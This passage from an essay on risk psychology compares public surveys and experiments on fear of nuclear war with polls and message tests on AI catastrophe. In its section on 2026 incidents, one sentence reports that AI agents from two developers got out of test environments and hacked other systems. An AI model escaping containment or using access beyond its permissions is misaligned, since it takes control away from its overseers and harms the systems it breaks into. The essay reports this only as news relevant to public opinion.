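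The comparison is a bit misleading, because cancer usually threatens to kill within a few years. A one-in-three chance spread evenly over 50 years is about 0.8% a year, or 8% over ten years, which fits the Gallup answers quite well. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1945 to 1983 without another nuclear attack would be about 73%, so the quiet decades were only weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

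That only partly explains why people worried so little, because a 0.8% yearly chance of death is still dozens of times the average American's chance of dying on the roads. The estimates may also not have been firm beliefs. People sometimes answer "50%" when they mean they have no idea, and a few such answers can raise an average a lot.

### Little worry and less action

When interviewers asked what emotions nuclear war brought to mind, people mentioned fear, terror and sadness, but most said they seldom thought about it. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, yet very few wrote to a politician, signed a petition or gave money to a campaign.

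Nuclear weapons' top rank on the dread factor is therefore compatible with people worrying about them very little from day to day. The ratings measure how people react when a researcher asks them about the hazard, which rarely happened to most people.

Many psychologists thought people were suppressing their fear. Fiske was sceptical, because people had little reason to think their actions would matter, and most do nothing political beyond voting, if that, on any subject. *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987) also warns of false consensus, in which psychologists active on nuclear issues assume that everyone else feels the same urgency.

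Findings on the few people who did act support this explanation. Antinuclear activists thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, had more concrete images of it and believed that citizens could help prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, reported little worry. They believed that nuclear war was likely and couldn't be prevented, but that they could survive it. Judging a catastrophe likely was evidently not enough to make people worry about it. These are correlations, though, and activism may have produced the activists' images and confidence rather than the reverse.

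### Naming nuclear war and rating it

How concerned the public seems also depends on whether the interviewer mentions nuclear war first. Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986), in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, found that few people named nuclear war when an open question asked for the country's most important problem, but many called it a serious threat when the question mentioned it.

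Both answers can be sincere, because an open question measures salience, or how readily a subject comes to mind, while a rating measures what people think once they are considering it. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested open questions in an experiment and concluded that, on balance, the answers reflect people's important concerns.

The wording of a survey question can still hide a concern. Yeager, Larson and Krosnick found that Americans rarely mentioned global warming or the environment when asked the standard question about the most important problem. When the researchers asked other people for the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody did anything to stop it, those were the most common answers. Rewording seems to have made less difference for nuclear war, which suggests that most people rarely thought about it.

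The public still seems to think little about nuclear war. *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (FrameWorks Institute, 2016) treats nuclear risk as a subject that campaigners have to make salient to Americans, and *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) describes the public's attitudes as low in salience and knowledge. Someone could cite the ratings as evidence that people fear nuclear war too much, or the open questions as evidence that they neglect it, possibly from the same survey.

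### Two films about nuclear attack

If people stayed calm because their images of nuclear war were vague, a concrete depiction should have alarmed them. Researchers ran dozens of studies on the effects of *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath that aired on American television in November 1983.

Fiske reports that the film made people think about nuclear war more, but only for several weeks. They also became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food and their own survival. Some felt more worried or hopeless for at least a couple of weeks, though not every study found these emotional effects. People who hadn't watched the film also thought about nuclear war more and felt more hopeless, so the publicity probably caused much of the change.

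More than a dozen studies of *The Day After*, which questioned people from minutes to months after the film, found no effect on their views about nuclear policy. The film also did not make nuclear war seem more likely. This seems to conflict with Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that a film about an accidental nuclear war would make such a war seem more probable. But *The Day After* concentrated on what happens after the bombs fall. A film that showed in detail how a war could start might have had a different effect.

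An earlier study, of the documentary *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had similar results. Viewers became more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their views on policy. Footage of the actual attacks thus seems to have affected viewers about as much as a drama did.

### Reading about burns and radiation

Later experiments have mostly asked Americans whether they would support using nuclear weapons against another country. Their answers don't measure perceived risk, because someone who approves of a strike may think nuclear war very unlikely, or may fear it and think the strike might prevent it.

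Koch and Wells (2019), in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?*, asked people to choose between a nuclear and a conventional attack on a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Without information about the consequences, 22% chose the nuclear attack. Among people who had read what each kind of attack would do to civilians, 14% did. The share who would approve if the president ordered a nuclear strike fell more, from 67% to 35%.

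A 32-point drop is large for a short text, but Koch and Wells report no follow-up, so the effect may have faded as quickly as that of *The Day After*. Vividness also may not have caused the drop. One participant had chosen the nuclear strike because it seemed to involve less suffering than a missile attack, and anyone who believed that would have learned something new from reading about burns and radiation sickness.

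Fear, as well as sympathy, may have reduced support. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022) summarises the fuller study, in which people who read about the harm to civilians felt more sympathy for them but may also have been thinking of similar harm at home. In a companion experiment, mentioning the risk of nuclear retaliation also reduced support.

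In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, Sagan and Valentino (2025) tested messages about the legality of nuclear weapons, their military usefulness and the precedent that using them would set. Most of the effects were modest, and opposing arguments, which people also hear outside experiments, could reverse them. The most effective message was that American use would make the country's adversaries more likely to use nuclear weapons in future, an argument about consequences that doesn't depend on picturing a burned city.

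In experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, Post, Västfjäll and colleagues (2026) found that opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected number of American troop deaths rose. People appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians could come to support it as the lesser evil when the alternative was an attack that would kill millions. The effect of imagining nuclear suffering therefore depends on what other deaths the question mentions.

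In preregistered experiments, Logan found that people who knew more about nuclear weapons, or to whom the issue was more salient, were less willing to support using them. That fits Koch and Wells's results, but people who already oppose nuclear weapons may be more likely to read about them.

These findings come from a rather scattered literature. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 articles published between 1987 and January 2024. Only 22% reported studies with representative samples of the general population, and only four studies were preregistered. Kause and her colleagues list the description–experience gap among the ideas that future research on nuclear weapons could use.

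### Survivors' testimony as experience

A survivor's talk is a description for the students who hear it, but it may also give them what Hertwig and Wulff call vicarious experience, an empathetic response to seeing what another person feels or does. This response seems to involve some of the same brain processes as having the experience oneself. Hertwig and Wulff leave open how closely it resembles personal experience in other ways.

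Whether a survivor's talk works more like experience or description may depend on which part of experience matters. Students who watch a survivor struggle to speak may well share some of the grief or fear. But in the choice experiments, people underweighted rare events mainly because they had seen too few of them. Testimony doesn't have that problem, because organisers choose speakers who lived through the rare event. As a sample of how often nuclear attacks happen, a survivor's talk is therefore much more like a description, however strong the feelings it arouses.

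Even people very close to a survivor can feel the difference between living through the bombing and hearing about it. In *Perceptions of death and memory transmission among residents of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, an interview study, a survivor's daughter says her father can talk about the bombing easily because he lived through it. She finds it very difficult to tell the story without that experience, and uses a picture-book play based on his memoir.

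Little controlled evidence exists on how survivors' testimony affects listeners. Takashi (2018), in *How have A-bomb survivors’ testimonies influenced American high school students?*, observed talks arranged by the group Hibakusha Stories and surveyed students about nuclear weapons. A survey of listeners can't by itself show what they would have thought without the talk. Researchers would need to randomly assign some classes to hear a survivor and others to read the same account, then question both groups again months later.

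Floods give a rough idea of how long such stories keep people careful. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of about 1,300 settlements in which people moved to safer ground after a major flood, but returned towards the river in the second generation. The children had presumably heard about the flood from their parents. They may also have had good reasons to want the land by the river, so the evidence is only suggestive.

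### Whether fear of nuclear war starts from Hiroshima

Hiroshima may have anchored people's fear of nuclear war by giving them a real event from which to judge any future one. Some people seem to start there. One person in the Pittsburgh survey answered "Death. Destruction. Chaos. Survival. Hiroshima." Fiske also found that beliefs about nuclear war had changed very little in four decades, despite crises, treaties and far more powerful weapons, which would make sense if those beliefs depended on an event in 1945.

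The details fit the example of Hiroshima less well. Far more people expected to die in a nuclear war in 1983 than in the 1950s, but if they had judged a future war by Hiroshima, their expectations should have been bleakest when the attack was recent. Their images also lacked the human suffering that dominates survivors' accounts, so most people had probably not learned about nuclear war mainly from survivors. And people in the 1980s imagined that nobody would be left, although many people survived Hiroshima.

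Growing arsenals better explain the change in expected survival. Fiske attributed the change to Americans' beliefs that the Soviet Union was ahead in the arms race and that a nuclear war could not be limited. Radioactive fallout from weapons tests was also a danger nearer home. *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026), a history of the period, attributes public fear in the early 1950s to the tests as well as to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

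Crises and political movements probably changed how often people thought about nuclear war more than what they believed about it. The number of surveys on the subject peaked after the first Soviet test, the invention of the hydrogen bomb, the Cuban missile crisis and the main arms treaties, and again in the early 1980s. It rose and fell with the number of magazine articles about nuclear war. Both counts partly reflect what interested researchers and editors, but the public probably noticed at least some of these events too. More recently, although the historical evidence from Hiroshima was the same, Kause and colleagues report that perceived risk from nuclear weapons rose substantially after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

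The effect of official warnings is harder to assess. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that Russians' support for using nuclear weapons stayed stable after the invasion of Ukraine, despite their government's nuclear threats. But the study measured support, and the threats could have frightened people without changing their support for using the weapons.

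Hiroshima also did not leave Americans with a firm moral rule against using nuclear weapons. Most continued to think the 1945 attacks had been necessary and proper. Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) described a hypothetical war with Iran, and a majority of respondents put protecting American troops and achieving American aims first when considering whether to use nuclear weapons. These findings are stronger evidence against a nuclear taboo than against the idea that Hiroshima anchored people's fear, because people can approve of the bombing and still be terrified of the same thing happening to them.

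Hiroshima probably convinced people that a nuclear attack was possible and terrible, and later weapons convinced them that they would not survive one. The surveys can't fully separate these influences, because none predate 1945 and nearly everyone questioned since has known about both the attacks and the arms race.

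## Surveys and message experiments on AI catastrophe

People imagining a nuclear war can start from Hiroshima, but there is no comparable event for AI catastrophe. Researchers therefore have to describe the catastrophe in their questions, and the description can change the answers a great deal.

Many pollsters avoid the problem by asking about AI in general. In the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 17% of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% expect a negative one. About two thirds think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The public is evidently gloomy about AI, but someone could give all of these answers because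 they worry about jobs, without thinking about mass death.

### AI on the dread and unknown-risk factors

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards on scales like those of the psychometric paradigm. The hazards were malware, phishing, identity theft, theft of passwords and other credentials, sharing information on social media, browsing the internet, and generative AI. Most scored high on the dread factor and low on unknown risk. Generative AI was the only one to score high on both, yet participants rated it and browsing as the least risky of the seven.

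This looks odd, because dread was the best predictor of perceived risk in the older questionnaires. It also predicted perceived risk here when the researchers analyzed each hazard separately. Participants who gave generative AI a higher dread score, for example, tended to think it riskier. But the comparison between hazards is uneven, because phishing and identity theft are crimes with no benefit to the victim, while generative AI is a tool that many of these workers probably found useful. The dread score also averaged five ratings, including how many people are exposed to the risk, so a very popular tool could score fairly high without frightening anyone.

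The researchers defined generative AI as software that creates text, images and video, and gave ChatGPT and DALL·E as examples. The ratings are therefore very weak evidence of how people see an AI catastrophe.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected a much larger set of ratings, covering 1,004 risks, including nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. They finished in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so the ratings are now mainly of historical interest. Their main lesson is about the map of risks by dread and unknown risk. The first dimension, which included dread and fatal consequences, correlated with average perceived risk at 0.82. The second explained only slightly more of the variation in the ratings than the third, fourth or fifth did, and some ratings that usually make up the unknown-risk factor,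 such as newness, were at least as closely related to the first dimension.

In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokolowska and Rey (2025) had 382 people rate 24 activities and technologies, nine of them chosen to reflect newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. They found the two usual factors, but these fitted individual participants' ratings only modestly well. Whether AI counts as "high in unknown risk" may therefore depend partly on which other hazards are on the list.

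Researchers sometimes assume that people see AI as novel and hard to control. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, call AI "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability" based on earlier work, without measuring this themselves. Using a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 American adults, they sorted people into four groups by their views on AI, and put 29% in a group they called "Extreme Alarm". The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it thought local driving hazards such as speeding were. Some of what looks like fear of AI may therefore be a general tendency to see danger.

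*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a German study, covers topics a bit closer to catastrophe. Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, from helping with everyday tasks to fighting wars. Each of 1,100 participants rated 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. Dolan (2025) reports in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* that people saw warfare, life-and-death decisions and the monitoring of private life as very risky. But their ratings of how likely a development was had little or no connection with their ratings of its risk.

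That result resembles the weaker version of probability neglect. But participants may have taken "risk" to mean how bad a development would be, and left out its probability because they had already given that in a separate answer. Either way, a high risk rating for an AI scenario is poor evidence that people expect it to happen.

Perceived benefit and risk together explained over 96% of the variation in overall value, and benefit mattered more. The figure seems to describe averages for the scenarios, which are much less noisy than individual answers, so it is less impressive than it sounds. One would also expect people's overall verdict on a technology to follow from its good and bad points.

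None of these studies included AI catastrophe as a separate hazard. If one did, people would almost automatically rate it as fatal and catastrophic, because by definition it kills very large numbers of people. It would therefore fall near the dreaded end of the map even if everyone thought it was science fiction. Researchers would learn more by asking how controllable people think it is and how they think its overall risk compares with that of nuclear war.

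### Causes of extinction, with and without a list

AI is much less prominent when people have to think of dangers for themselves, as nuclear war was in the surveys of the 1980s. In summer 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. A year earlier, the polling company YouGov had shown British people a list of possible causes and let them pick up to three. These older figures can be compared, with some care:

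| Cause | Named without a list, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The figure for nuclear war among people who weren't given a list is too low for a fair comparison, because many of them wrote only "war". If those answers are included, 75% mentioned war or weapons of mass destruction.

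AI is the only cause in the table that people clearly chose more often when given a list. The real difference is probably larger than 9% without a list against 17% with one, because nearly everyone in the 2024 survey, which had no list, gave three answers, while people in the YouGov poll picked about two on average. AI made up roughly 3% of all answers without a list and 8% or 9% with one.

Rethink Priorities offers two possible reasons. People may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and a pollster's list shows them that it is an acceptable answer. If the first explanation is right, AI catastrophe is far from most people's minds, whereas the second would mean that the open question misses a concern they already have. Interviews in which people explain their answers might help distinguish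 the two explanations.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, got similar results with an open question. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction by 2100. All these surveys predate the events of 2025 and 2026, so the current figures could well be higher. The answers also show only which causes come to mind, and someone who names AI may think extinction from any cause is almost impossible.

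### Concern, worry and priority

In the most recent question about survival, asked by Quinnipiac in September 2026, a far higher share of respondents (73%) were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026).

The 9% and 73% figures measure different things, so they don't show that concern about AI catastrophe rose from 9% to 73% in two years. The first is the share of British people who thought of AI as one of three causes of extinction, and the second is the share of Americans who expressed some concern once a pollster had raised the subject. The phrase "could threaten" also sets a low bar. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% can truthfully say they are somewhat concerned, and the 73% includes them along with people who are very concerned.

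Two American surveys from summer 2023 show how much wording can matter. In June, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 people recruited online, half of whom had just spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot. Most disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world". *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the results, but its headline is a misleading guide to opinion in 2026 because the answers were almost three years old.

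In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing the risk that AI will wipe out humanity should be a global priority, alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed. The wording came from a public statement that hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed that May.

The samples differed, but the same person could easily give both answers. A homeowner can want a good fire service without worrying about fires. The second question also asked people to agree that something dangerous deserves attention, and it mentioned no costs or competing priorities. When Harvard students answered the same question in 2024, only about 40% agreed, so the wording doesn't guarantee a majority.

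People seem to give AI much less priority when they have to rank it against other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In the same period, around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. As with nuclear war, many people say they are concerned about AI when asked, but few consider it one of the main problems.

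Some people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. Eileen Yam, who works on AI surveys at Pew, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that on some questions about AI roughly a fifth of people choose "not sure" when they can. If a survey doesn't offer that option, those people have to choose another answer or skip the question. Nobody can then tell from the totals how many of the "somewhat concerned" would have preferred to say that they didn't know.

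### Why the median and the most common estimate differ

Some surveys ask for a probability, which at least gives everyone the same scale. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was about 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%.

Both figures can be right. Here is an invented example with 100 people:

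| Chance of extinction | People who give this answer |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20 |
| 5% | 12 |
| 10% | 14 |
| 15% | 10 |
| 25% | 12 |
| 50% | 17 |
| 80% | 15 |

The most common answer is 1%, although 80 of the 100 people gave a higher one. The median is 15%, and a few very high answers raise the mean to about 27%. A journalist could truthfully report any of the three as what people think.

People who consider extinction practically impossible are likely to choose the same tiny number, while people who take it seriously can choose anything from 5% to 99%. The sceptics' answer can therefore be the most common one even when they are a small minority. A median of 15% may simply fall between a group of sceptics and a group of worried people, some of whom answered 50% because they had no idea, even if few people believe the chance is 15%.

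Experts' answers are also spread out. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Comparisons of the public with experts should at least use the same kind of average for both, and preferably the same question. Setting the public's 15% beside the experts' 5% makes the public look more worried, even though the experts' question covered more outcomes and had no 2100 deadline.

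### Headlines about catastrophe

A few researchers have tested how hearing more about AI catastrophe affects people, which polls can't show. In the largest project, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

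The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more afraid of it. But participants were still much more worried about present harms, including biased decisions and lost jobs, and the headlines did not distract them from these.

The experiments tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing. The results are evidence against both this complaint and a strict version of the finite pool of worry. This evidence is better than that from the Argentine farmers because the researchers compared people who had read different headlines. But people who answer questions about AI one after another don't have to choose between their concerns. Worry might still run short over months, when people have to decide which campaigns to support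 and which news to follow, and briefly showing people headlines can't test that.

One possible reason people worry more about present harms is that they have heard of actual cases, so these harms come to mind more easily. They may also think these harms are more likely, and it is reasonable to worry more about a probable job loss than about an improbable disaster. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these reasons, but it suggests that telling people about a catastrophe is not enough to make it their main worry about AI.

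### Eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, tested which warnings might persuade people to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (meaning human extinction). In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling.

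This method stops people from calling every message compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average, alongside different competing messages, so the researchers could score all 18.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and existential risk last. Trippenbach and colleagues slightly overstate this result in their abstract, where they write that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

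A forced choice can only rank messages, so the test could not measure how much any of the 18 moved people. It had no control group that saw no messages, and the researchers did not check whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician. Each theme also had only three messages, and one unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health considerably. A better-written warning about extinction might also have done better.

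The researchers give three psychological reasons for the weak result: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI. Their results don't fit the first reason well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better. The third seems more promising, because most people can picture a bomb or a lost job, but an AI takeover is harder to picture except as something from a film.

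The 1983 television film *The Day After* left viewers' opinions on nuclear policy unchanged, but Trippenbach and colleagues treat it as a counterexample because they consider it a success in influencing opinion on nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear war was less abstract at the time because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This argument about experience is interesting, but it may be unnecessary in the film's case.

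### An evening at Harvard

Much longer exposure to the argument seems to have a larger effect, at least by the end of the evening. In March 2026, about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Co-author Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments and also prompting him to explain his case, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

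In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 89 audience members estimated how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

The median makes the change sound bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median can jump by 20 points when only a few people near the middle move up one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 gave a higher answer and six gave a lower one.

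People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed more:

| How much people had heard about the argument | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This would be expected if people were responding to the arguments, since those who had already heard them had less reason to change their minds. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers. The apparent fall among experts comes from two people, who described themselves as experts.

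The event had no control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed without it. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. Forty people answered the first survey but could not be matched to a second one. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the remaining answers would exaggerate the effect.

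The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate beforehand was already ten times the AI researchers' median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so there was little room for an increase, and the figure rose only to 96%. The results might be very different for people who would never attend such an event. The second survey came straight after the discussion, so it couldn't measure how long the change lasted.

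The estimates are conditional on companies facing little interference. Someone who answers 70%, but thinks governments have an even chance of stepping in and would certainly prevent the catastrophe if they did, puts the overall chance at 35%. Quoting the 70% as the audience's forecast would double that person's overall estimate.

With those reservations, the Harvard talk can be compared with *The Day After*. The film dwelt on the aftermath of nuclear war and did not make such a war seem more likely, while the speaker at Harvard explained how an AI catastrophe could come about, and estimates of its likelihood rose. This difference fits Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion about convincing scenarios, but it fits equally well with people being persuaded by a good argument. To separate these explanations, researchers could give one group a vivid story about an AI takeover and another the same reasoning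 in dry prose, then question both groups again some months later.

### Opinion after the incidents of 2026

According to a December 2026 Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Like small reactor accidents, such incidents should have high signal potential, because people may conclude that the developers are not fully in control.

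The public polls with figures for both 2025 and 2026 are a crude way to look for an effect. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the answers to a question about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
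| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share who were more concerned than excited rose by only two points between 2025 and 2026, which may well be chance. Pew conducted the 2026 survey in late June, so the answers can't reflect anything people learned later that year. The only large change was a 14-point rise between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so this rise seems to have come as people started using it and hearing about it, not after an accident.

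Another poll series did show a marked change. Semafor reports that in a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten American adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Among people under 30, the share was nearly half. According to Gallup, attitudes had been improving for the previous two years. The shift was strongest among young adults, who had also become more sceptical about how businesses use AI and what it will do to jobs. This suggests that the shift reflects worries about work at least as much as fear of escaped agents.

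Neither poll included a question about catastrophe or was timed around the incidents, so the polls can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's views on catastrophe. Answers about daily life might not reflect a small effect on fear of catastrophe, and they could change a lot for unrelated reasons.

Internet searches can be compared more finely by date, although only for earlier events. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the researchers and executives published their statement, but remained rare. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" rose after news reports of suicides after conversations with chatbots, and rose most in August 2025, after reports about a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI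 regulation" did not rise noticeably until then.

A single identifiable victim thus seems to have attracted more interest than hundreds of experts warning of a danger to everyone. This fits the message test, in which warnings about children did well and warnings about extinction did badly. But people search for what is in the news, and we can't tell from a search whether someone is frightened, curious or writing an essay. Interest in one kind of harm may also not change how likely people think another kind is.

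To measure how an incident affects fear of catastrophe, researchers would need to ask the same people for their estimates shortly before and after it, which usually takes luck, as it did with Chernobyl. They could also describe the escaped agents to a random half of a sample and then ask everyone how likely an AI catastrophe is. That would show how the news affects people who read it, but not how many people noticed it at the time.

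## Whether these findings show fear of AI catastrophe to be too high or too low

Better surveys could show how afraid people are of an AI catastrophe and how much an incident changes that, but not whether people are too afraid, because that also depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Writers have nevertheless used the psychology of risk to argue both that the public is too frightened of AI and that it isn't frightened enough.

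### The argument that people are too afraid

In full, the argument has four premises:

- People know about AI catastrophe mainly from vivid stories, especially films.
- Vivid stories make an event seem more likely than it is.
- Dread makes people pay little attention to how unlikely the event is.
- People give small probabilities too much weight when they read about them.

Critics usually make only part of this argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and gave each a short text about AI to read. One dismissed the text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another, when asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, contrasts researchers'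 everyday worries with "attention-grabbing extinction narratives".

Some of the best material for this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects its conclusion and later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the draft of *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter published in book form in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) complained that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were a historical case that might repeat itself, and called this generalizing from fictional evidence.

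It also describes how added detail can make a story more convincing but less probable. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

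That experiment, and those in which people imagined an election result, support the premise that stories can make an event seem more likely. But *The Day After* did not make nuclear war seem more likely to its viewers, and nobody has shown that *The Terminator* made an AI catastrophe seem more likely. Listing the ways a disaster could happen may also raise people's estimates of its probability. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of second-hand smoke, which should seem more dangerous when a warning names asthma, lung cancer and heart disease separately. The increase could correct an underestimate, though, because people tend to forget causes that aren't listed.

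The evidence for the premise about dread comes mostly from other hazards. Italian workers rated generative AI high on dread but low on overall risk, and no one has tested whether people neglect the probability of an AI catastrophe.

The argument that people fear AI catastrophe too much because they overweight small probabilities assumes that the risk is low, which is what critics and worriers disagree about. The evidence for overweighting comes from gambles. On prospect theory's curve for losses, a 5% chance has a weight of about 11%, but a 50% chance has a weight of only 45%. By this curve, someone who believes that disaster is as likely as not would worry slightly too little.

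### The argument that people are not afraid enough

The opposite argument has three premises:

- Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe, so people judge it unlikely.
- The harm is too large and abstract to arouse much feeling.
- More than a billion people use AI every week without a catastrophe, which makes warnings less convincing.

Yudkowsky argued that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced one. Familiar hazards may also limit what people can imagine, as they did for people living on flood plains. When dams prevent ordinary floods, people feel safe and take fewer precautions. Yudkowsky cites a 1978 report that the rare floods that still get through then do enough damage to raise the average yearly damage from floods.

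Hertwig and Wulff add an example in which early experience misleads almost everyone. Most young smokers feel fine for years, and their risk of dying from lung cancer rises steeply only much later. If AI systems become dangerous only once they are far more capable, early users' experience could mislead them in the same way.

The memory experiments give this argument limited support, because they mostly concerned causes of death that people had heard of and that had killed somebody. The choice experiments are a better guide to dangers people haven't heard of, but most people have heard that AI might kill everyone. Hertwig and Wulff themselves describe applying the gamble results to real risks as an "exercise in extrapolation".

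The premise about abstract harm fits the idea of psychic numbing and is supported by studies of what people will pay to prevent harm. Researchers asked people how much extra tax they would accept to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In another study, a 600-fold increase in the stated risk of death from chlorinated water only quadrupled what people would pay to avoid it.

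These results suggest that people who worry about a disaster killing a million people will worry only a little more about extinction, but they don't show that people worry too little about either. Yudkowsky also suspected that people think about extinction in a different frame of mind, calmly discussing the death of everyone even though a proposal to destroy Paris would horrify them. He acknowledges that this is anecdotal.

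The premise about safe use has the most direct experimental support, because fifty safe clicks made people less responsive to a warning. But the experiment involved losing $15, and people may respond differently to a warning about their own deaths. The experiment also does not show how much a safe record should reassure them.

### What a billion safe uses can rule out

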